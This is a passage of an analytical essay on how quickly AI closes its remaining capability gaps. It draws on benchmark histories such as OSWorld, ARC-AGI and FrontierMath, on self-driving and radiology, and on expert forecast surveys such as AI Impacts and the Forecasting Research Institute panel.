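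Cost can also keep a feasible task out of the data. In Imas's example, a firm must spend $10 million to automate one task in a 20-task job. If people still have to do the other 19, the firm keeps paying its workers and gains relatively little, but if those 19 are already automated, the same investment can eliminate the job. A commenter on his article pointed out that automation could then come very abruptly, because firms would wait until only one task remained.

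Such a wave of automation would look as if AI had gained one capability that all the tasks required, even if it had learned them separately over many years. Conversely, if AI gained such a capability tomorrow, firms might still take years to change their software, rules and procedures. Usage data would then show coverage growing slowly, as if AI were learning the tasks one by one.

Researchers would have to give models a task that is missing from usage data, along with the necessary records and tools, to learn whether it is beyond AI, as in expert-graded tests. Usage data are more useful for choosing which tasks to test. A task is more likely to be beyond AI if people on several services have often tried it and given up, especially if they still use AI for the rest of the same job.

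### Why use does not prove that AI completed the task

A conversation can match an occupational task even if nobody did that task. Anthropic may classify a question about diet as a dietitian's work even if the person is just planning a meal. About 12% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were coursework, and a student's practice problem can resemble a professional's assignment. In an example from Anthropic, a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture. Claude might have written the notes, but the teacher still has to give the lecture.

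Companies also rely on AI models to judge whether a conversation succeeded. Claude rated itself successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 49% of requests through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the model. Anthropic compared these ratings with human ones on a small set of conversations and considers them accurate only in direction. The ratings don't reflect whether a user later discarded the answer or found a mistake in it, because neither Claude nor the researchers have that information.

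The two rates aren't directly comparable either. In a conversation, the user can correct Claude and ask again, whereas the API data consist of single requests and replies. Through the API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, probably in part because users divided long tasks into steps and checked each one. Success on a long task done this way is evidence of what a person and an AI can do together.

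Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, its success rate will be higher than it would be on all the tasks in their jobs. If they give better models harder work, the success rate could stay the same while the models' abilities improve.

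## How long known gaps have taken to close

Tests with a launch date and a human score provide a better record of how long a gap lasts than usage data, which can't show this. On some of these tests, AI has gone from almost no success to beating the human score in less than two years. Progress has been much slower in driving and radiology, two jobs that prominent researchers expected AI to take over early.

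### Five tests made of problems AI could not solve

Researchers built the tests in the table because the leading models of the time did badly on the kinds of problems they contain. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple video games without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 specialist questions, and OSWorld consists of ordinary computer tasks.

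| Test | Launch | Human score | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 72.4% | 12.2% | 86.0% (August 2026, revised tasks) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | none for the whole exam | under 10% | 48.4% (February 2026, without tools) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 60% on average | under 5% | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | none | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected problems) |
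| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | 0.50% | 62.7% (September 2026, Standard harness) |

AI passed the human score on OSWorld in March 2026, 23 months after the benchmark's launch, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists a specialised agent system at 90.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, AI passed the average person after 11 months, but it has not matched people as a group. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6%.

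The gap on FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months to close. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The launch score isn't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut them from 50 to 43.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Letting models search the web and run code raised the best score to only 53.1% in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the exam. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that published studies contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. A November 2026 comparison by Google DeepMind gives scores of up to 58.8% on HLE-Diamond, a different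 version of the exam, so these scores can't be added to the earlier record.

#### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% less than six months after the benchmark's launch. The scoring exaggerates the rise. A model loses points for taking more actions than people do, and the formula squares the ratio, so a model that completes a level in ten times as many actions earns only 1% for it. Some models that scored close to zero may therefore have been completing levels, but with many more actions than people needed.

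Both scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra also scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Because the test conditions differ, the earlier 0.50% should be compared with 62.7%, not 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness.

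With its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score on the Standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with Sol. Much of the models' apparent inability to figure out unfamiliar games therefore came from failing to retain what they had already worked out. But Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, so the model itself had improved too.

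### Whether the gaps closed in the same releases

Two of the gaps nearly closed in one release. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 as well as the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The shared-cause view would predict simultaneous gains like these, even on tasks that seem to have little in common, such as research mathematics and unfamiliar video games.

Other releases narrowed one gap much more than another. Google DeepMind reports that scores rose from 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro to 77.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, but only from 37.5% to 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The odds of success rose about 7.5-fold on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 1.3-fold on the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, even though the same organisation designed both sets of puzzles.

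That spring, newer models improved on many tests but barely improved on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (ddxgz) reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The first large gains came in the summer.

The gaps look closer together when measured by calendar date instead of by time since each test's release. The tests came out over almost two years, yet AI passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2, passed people on OSWorld and nearly finished FrontierMath Tier 4 within about seven months, from February to September 2026. This is some evidence that progress was broad, but the table leaves out older tests that AI had already mastered, and including them would lengthen the period.

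New gaps were also easy to find. In Google DeepMind's November comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% on a test of following links through very long inputs but 9.6% on SWE-sweep, a programming test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 87.2%, on a revised computer-use test but scored only 3.6% on SWE-sweep. The best models of late 2026 were therefore still very uneven, although these figures come from a company comparing its own models with its rivals'.

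### General improvement or work aimed at the tests

Publishing a test encourages people to work on it. *ARC Prize 2025* had 1,455 competing teams, and in 2026 ARC Prize awarded $37,500 for the best open solutions to ARC-AGI-3 by the end of June. By late July, an outside team had reported a perfect score on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Its system used a general model to build and test a working model of each game's rules. The secret games are a stricter test, but the result shows how quickly people can build a system for a published problem.

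Companies may also train on similar puzzles. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of numbers and noticed that the model referred to the colours the numbers stand for. The instructions had not mentioned colours, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. It still had to solve puzzles it had not seen, but its gains may not extend to less familiar kinds of reasoning. OpenAI funded much of the work on FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch AI holds some back.

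When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its popular index in October 2026 with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The drop suggests how much the choice of tests matters. These models may have owed more of their scores to practice on public tests, and they may also be worse at ambiguous work.

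#### Selecting problems because models fail them

Test makers often keep the problems that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. A question that a model gets right one time in five still has an 80% chance of being kept if the model tries it once, so a test selected this way contains some problems that the model can already sometimes solve. The model's score on those problems can rise when it is retested, even if it hasn't improved.

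Closure times on published tests are probably too short to apply to all remaining tasks, because of this selection and the effort that tests attract. Handling a small firm's complaints, for example, has no prize attached, and no program can grade the result. The same selection can also make it look as if there will always be more gaps. Researchers replace tests that models have mastered with ones that models fail, so new hard tests would appear every year even if the number of tasks AI can't do were falling fast.

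### How OSWorld 2.0 reopened a gap

The original OSWorld tested computer use on short tasks. AI's high scores suggested that it could do these as well as people. Faults in the test were unlikely to explain the scores, because XLANG Lab, which created it, had fixed more than 300 problems. In mid-2026, the lab released OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer tasks such as filing an expense claim or completing a visa form. People take a median of about 1.6 hours on each, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly 50 times as long as on the original tasks.

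*OSWorld2.0* reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs in full. Length alone might explain a result that low. On a curve with METR's average slope for software tasks, making a task 50 times longer would reduce success from 86% to about 17%. The slope for computer use could be different, but the calculation shows that a new gap can appear without any new kind of difficulty.

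However, the new jobs add other difficulties. Information changes while the AI is working, and most jobs involve several applications. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents lose track of these changes, repeat earlier work and act on outdated plans. Allowing more steps doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the jobs whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

Failures are concentrated in particular jobs. Claude Opus 5, which has the highest result on the leaderboard, completed 44.33% of jobs in full and earned 77.67% of the available credit. If it had passed each of a job's roughly 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.67%, it would have completed only about 0.1% of the jobs. On the jobs it didn't complete, it earned about 60% of the credit on average.

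It is hard to say how fast this second gap is closing. Snorkel AI lists two scores for Opus 5 at its maximum setting, 44.33% and 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks results on such tests, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report results for only part of the test. The leaderboard also has no human success rate.

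### Self-driving from 1995 to robotaxis

In 1995 a Mercedes fitted with cameras and computers by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove to Denmark and back, covering about 95% of the distance without human intervention. That year, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the previous year's race, none had travelled more than eight miles.

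Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2015, one of its cars drove a blind man with nobody else inside. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 25 years after the drive to Denmark. In February 2026, it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Both services have probably grown since, but most places still have no driverless taxis.

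#### Rare events

Ordinary driving was easier to automate than unusual situations. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart as a tow truck pulled it backwards at an angle. Waymo's software had incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go.

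Fixing such failures can take several attempts. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including some after a software update meant to prevent this. Waymo then issued a recall to correct the software again.

Even a safe system takes a long time to prove itself. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. If *r* is the human death rate per mile, the distance is

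*m* = ln(20) / *r*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *m* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence that a machine can drive better than people where Waymo operates, although the company did the analysis itself. It doesn't show that the cars could drive anywhere, and Waymo's staff still advise them remotely in ambiguous situations.

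#### Rules and costs

Rules are the reason some cities have no driverless taxis, but they account for only part of the delay. Arizona has allowed driverless cars since 2018, yet Waymo did not offer motorway rides to the public in Phoenix until November 2025. The remaining obstacles there were the technology, the time needed to test it and the cost of expanding.

In other cases it is harder to separate a lack of ability from other obstacles. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited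 the time and money needed to expand. The car had failed to recognize that someone was underneath it, but lost trust and high costs also helped end the project.

In trucking, a manufacturer's caution delayed the use of a driverless system that its developer, Aurora, considered ready. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

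### Radiology since Hinton's prediction

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. That period has ended, and AI can match radiologists at some parts of reading images but has not replaced them.

In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The next year, John Zech and colleagues found that similar programs often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training images. The programs could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which could help them score well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

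The best evidence of benefit to patients comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 105,000 women. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in 2026, also showed that slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, with 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial shows that AI can do part of the work well, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

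American hospitals still want more radiologists. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and was wrong about timing but not direction.

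Employment is a poor measure of what AI can do. If software makes scans quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them, and the number of radiologists can rise even as AI does more of the reading. US rules also require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, however good the software is.

Europe provides a partial test of what happens without that requirement. In 2022 the company Oxipit received certification there for software that reports some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Although the law permitted automation, the software covered only the easier part of the work. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to doctors. Its makers also have a financial reason to be cautious, because liability for one missed tumour can cost far more than the software saves on a routine scan.

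### Why these jobs took longer than the tests

Part of the difference comes from the standard of success. People score 72.4% on OSWorld, so an AI can beat them while failing more than a quarter of the tasks. The car that drove itself 95% of the way to Denmark in 1995 would have met that standard, but taxi passengers need a car that also handles the other 5%, including situations its developers have never seen.

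The starting dates also differ. The count for a test starts when researchers publish it, often when models are already close to making progress, while the count for driving starts with a demonstration on 1990s hardware. Counting from 2009, when Google's project began, shortens the wait for a public driverless service from 25 years to 11, which is still about six times as long as AI took to outperform people on OSWorld.

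#### Whether general models would have been faster

One objection is that the early self-driving cars and radiology programs were narrow systems, so their slow progress is weak evidence about models that learn from a large part of human knowledge. A narrow program that detects pneumonia won't find a broken rib unless someone trains it to. A person recognises a badly towed truck without having practised on one, and a general model might too.

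In 2025, researchers in India gave general models 50 difficult radiology cases in a test called Radiology's Last Exam. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5 30%. About two months later, the same group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. A general model had outscored trainees on a wide mix of conditions without a separate program for each. With only 50 cases, though, the 51% could easily be off by ten points or more, and diagnosis is only one part of a radiologist's job.

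In 2024, Waymo researchers adapted Google's Gemini into EMMA, a model that turns camera images directly into a planned route. Training one model to plan, detect objects and map the road worked better than training a separate model for each task. But EMMA could process only a few images at a time, could not use the cars' laser and radar sensors, and required too much computation to run easily in a car. By December 2025, Waymo was describing a more limited role for Gemini's general knowledge. Its driving system included a Gemini-trained component to interpret unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire, and a faster component to process the sensor data.

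General models may therefore shorten the part of the delay caused by situations missing from the training data. They don't reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because a company needs just as much evidence about rare deaths whichever kind of model is driving.

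## What forecasts and expert surveys assume about the last tasks

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at everything. The combined forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

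### Two wordings of nearly the same question

The first question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second question is about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation, possibly long before anyone uses them that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the second date as later because it also requires economic deployment, but the question includes no such requirement.

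Taken literally, the two dates conflict. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no one gave both answers. Those asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have made them think of harder obstacles.

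The 69 years therefore show that a forecast for "everything" depends heavily on what people picture when they answer. They are not a forecast of how long the last tasks will take after the rest.

AI Impacts also varied the question format. Half the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. The first format tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both formats and both wordings, and recommends reporting a range. In that analysis, experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. They disagree widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

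### Whether the gap is shrinking

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The new dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The last column of the table divides the wait for every occupation by the wait for every task, both counted from the year of the survey.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Years between | Ratio of waits |
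|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but the waits for every task and for every occupation shrank by about the same proportion. Researchers seem to expect faster progress overall, without expecting the hardest work to follow proportionally closer behind the rest. The 2023 forecast has a similar pattern at earlier dates, with a 10% chance for every task by 2027 and for every occupation by 2037, which were four and 14 years away.

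Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. The answers also predate most of the progress in AI agents described earlier.

The dates for individual milestones are better evidence about the spread between tasks, because they don't depend on comparing the two wordings. In the 2023 forecasts, the researchers as a group gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Their 50% date for "every task" was 19 years later. They therefore expected AI to master tasks over decades, although part of such a gap can appear even if a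 forecaster doesn't expect any particular task to be late.

### How the same forecasts for single tasks give different dates for the last

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of 100 tasks by 2040. The chance that it masters all of them by then could be anywhere from almost zero to 90%, depending on how correlated the dates are when AI masters each task. The table uses the earlier model, in which each date has a shared part and a separate part, both normally distributed.

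| Arrival-date correlation | Chance that AI masters all 100 tasks by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 85% |
| 1 | 90% |

Two forecasters could make the same forecast for each task and still disagree by decades about full automation, because they assume different correlations between the tasks. If a survey collects only the final date, readers can't tell whether forecasters disagree about the individual tasks or about the correlation.

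In February 2026, a staff member at Epoch AI forecast when AI would be able to do three of his tasks and how long he would keep his job. He gave AI an even chance of rebuilding a complex interactive economic model by late 2027, of transferring an article between websites by mid-2028, and of writing a good article, with two rounds of comments, by late 2028 or early 2029. All three dates fall within about a year and a half. But he expects to keep his job for "a handful more years" after that, because he would move to other work as AI took over these tasks. For instance, if AI could prepare questions for a podcast, he would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

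He argues that people underestimate this extra time when they reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will do that activity. They often can't see the next obstacle until AI has removed the current one. His own forecast allows for unknown obstacles, but only by judgement, since he has no list of them.

### The interval in the AI Futures model

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model that explicitly covers the time between two milestones. The first major milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. A later one is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

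Once AI can do the programming, progress depends more on *research taste*, the skill of choosing useful experiments and interpreting their results. Four main inputs determine how long the next stage takes:

- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how much better taste speeds up research
- how fast new ideas become harder to find
- how much computing power is available for experiments

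The time between the two milestones depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose ten years of research at the normal pace separate them. If AI makes research five times as fast at the start, and this multiple grows exponentially with progress to 25 at the end, the interval lasts about one year. If AI only doubles the pace throughout, it lasts five. The calculation is simplified and the values are invented, but they show how forecasters who agree on how much research remains between the milestones can disagree on how long it will take.

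The model also uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. A shorter doubling time means the automated coder, the first milestone, arrives sooner. It affects the interval after that milestone only indirectly, for example if AI companies reach the milestone while still adding chips quickly.

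The model makes the shared-cause assumption in its last step. It simulates AI research, but not law, medicine and management individually. An obstacle specific to one of those fields can therefore lengthen the interval only if the modellers include it in their estimate of the overall distance. Tom Davidson's compute gap has the same limitation. The assumption is reasonable if automated researchers can solve each field's problems quickly, but much weaker if those problems require slow experiments or records that nobody has kept.

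Other forecasters doubt that research will accelerate so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that some two-year period in the next few years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speedup. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%, but raised this to 18% for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

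### Erdil's case for several decades

Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. He bases his median forecast for automating all remote work, 20 years from April 2025, on two calculations about the size of the AI industry, not on this estimate.

The first uses revenue. Remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Erdil multiplies this by four to get a world total of about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, continued its exponential revenue growth, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling, so reaching it would take much longer. Internet companies' revenue doubled every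 year in the 1990s, but later grew ten times more slowly.

The second calculation is based on computing power and Moravec's paradox. Erdil expects AI to be slow and expensive to run on the remaining work, although people assume the opposite because it is fast at narrow tasks such as writing and coding. An agent may have to generate a lot of reasoning before each action, interpret images of a screen, and keep a long project in its context. He thinks AI will initially need at least as much computation as the people it replaces.

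He assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ in late 2024, so matching all those brains would take about 2,000 times that capacity. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, $10 trillion of annual spending would buy about ten times the necessary capacity in 20 years.

Both calculations concern how much work AI does, whereas an arrival date concerns whether AI can do a task. An AI could match a competent worker at every remote task even if the world had only enough chips to replace a few of them. His argument about data is more relevant to ability, because an AI that lacks examples of a kind of work may do it badly no matter how many chips it has.

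Some evidence supports the Epoch AI staff member's view of costs. Researchers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project in the Remote Labor Index, where the median freelancer charged $200. At the full $150 per project, each success would have cost about $950, counting the failed attempts. His forecasts also fit Moravec's paradox. Transferring an article between websites takes him only two hours, but he expects AI to learn this after it learns to build the economic model, which he thinks would take a person several days.

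#### Testing the forecast against growth since 2025

People who expect faster automation reply that AI keeps beating cautious forecasts. Some observations in Erdil's essay can be used to test this reply. In April 2025 he wrote that Nvidia's annualized revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion a quarter, and he took this as a sign that exponential growth was already slowing. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reported that the latest quarter's revenue was up 106% on a year earlier, which means annualized revenue grew by an average of almost $50 billion a quarter over that year.

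Revenue at AI companies also rose quickly. Erdil estimated that the whole industry's revenue was probably in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic alone had passed that level by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026).

Nvidia's revenue growth did not slow as early as Erdil expected, but this shortens his forecast only somewhat. Revenue in the latest quarter was equivalent to $385 billion a year, which is 5.7 doublings below $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% after each doubling, it would take about 16 years, until around 2042. The forecast still depends mostly on the assumed slowdown, and 16 months of faster growth can't show whether revenue will keep doubling at 50 times its 2026 level.

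Revenue is also a poor test of the argument about the last tasks. Companies can earn a great deal from programming alone, so revenue could grow rapidly even if AI remained slow, expensive or unreliable at other remote work.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists and other experts about AI's abilities and effects. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

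The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Combining the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

The word "every" makes this a forecast about the last occupation. AI that surpassed top professionals in all but one occupation would not qualify, so an expert who expects long delays in a few occupations and one who expects slow progress everywhere could give the same date. The panel's date is eight years later than the newest AI Impacts date for every task, even though AI Impacts includes physical work. The panel's higher standard and differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, so the two surveys can't be combined to estimate when robots will catch up.

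Readers can easily misinterpret the answers to this question because panellists are predicting what other panellists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after critics pointed out such a mistake, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This doesn't mean that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, since someone could predict 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario.

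*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the effects economists expect even if AI becomes very capable. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*.

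Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a forecast that, if the study's scenario happens, 55% of American adults will still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% at the time of the survey. This could mean that economists expect many tasks to remain beyond AI for 20 years. They could equally expect firms to adopt AI slowly, or people to move into new work and jobs where customers prefer a person. The participation rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons is behind the forecast.

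### Why errors about benchmarks may not apply to the last tasks

The institute has also compared the panel's forecasts with AI's benchmark results. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This does not necessarily mean that experts' dates for general AI are too late by a similar amount.

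Whether the last tasks also come early depends on why the forecasts were wrong. If 20 benchmarks all reached human level three years earlier than experts expected, that would suggest a common cause. If the cause were cheaper computing or a better general training method, the last tasks should also come early. If AI companies had instead trained heavily on work that resembles the benchmarks, tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark could remain as far away as before. A forecaster who thought general progress and benchmark-specific training usually contribute equally would expect the last tasks to come about a year and a half early.

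Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after OpenAI released the test. Yet the Epoch staff member who tried contemporary models on three of his own tasks could not use any of the results. Someone who had forecast AI's effect on his job from its GDPval score would have overestimated it.

Experts have also expected AI to master whole occupations too soon, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he predicted that it would soon outperform radiologists. But the date by which AI Impacts respondents expect AI to be able to do every task has moved earlier in each survey since 2016, and the date for every occupation moved earlier in the last two. Well-calibrated forecasters should not repeatedly revise their dates in the same direction, so this is some evidence that researchers underestimate general progress too. The revised dates are still only opinions, though, and nobody can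 check them until AI masters the last task.
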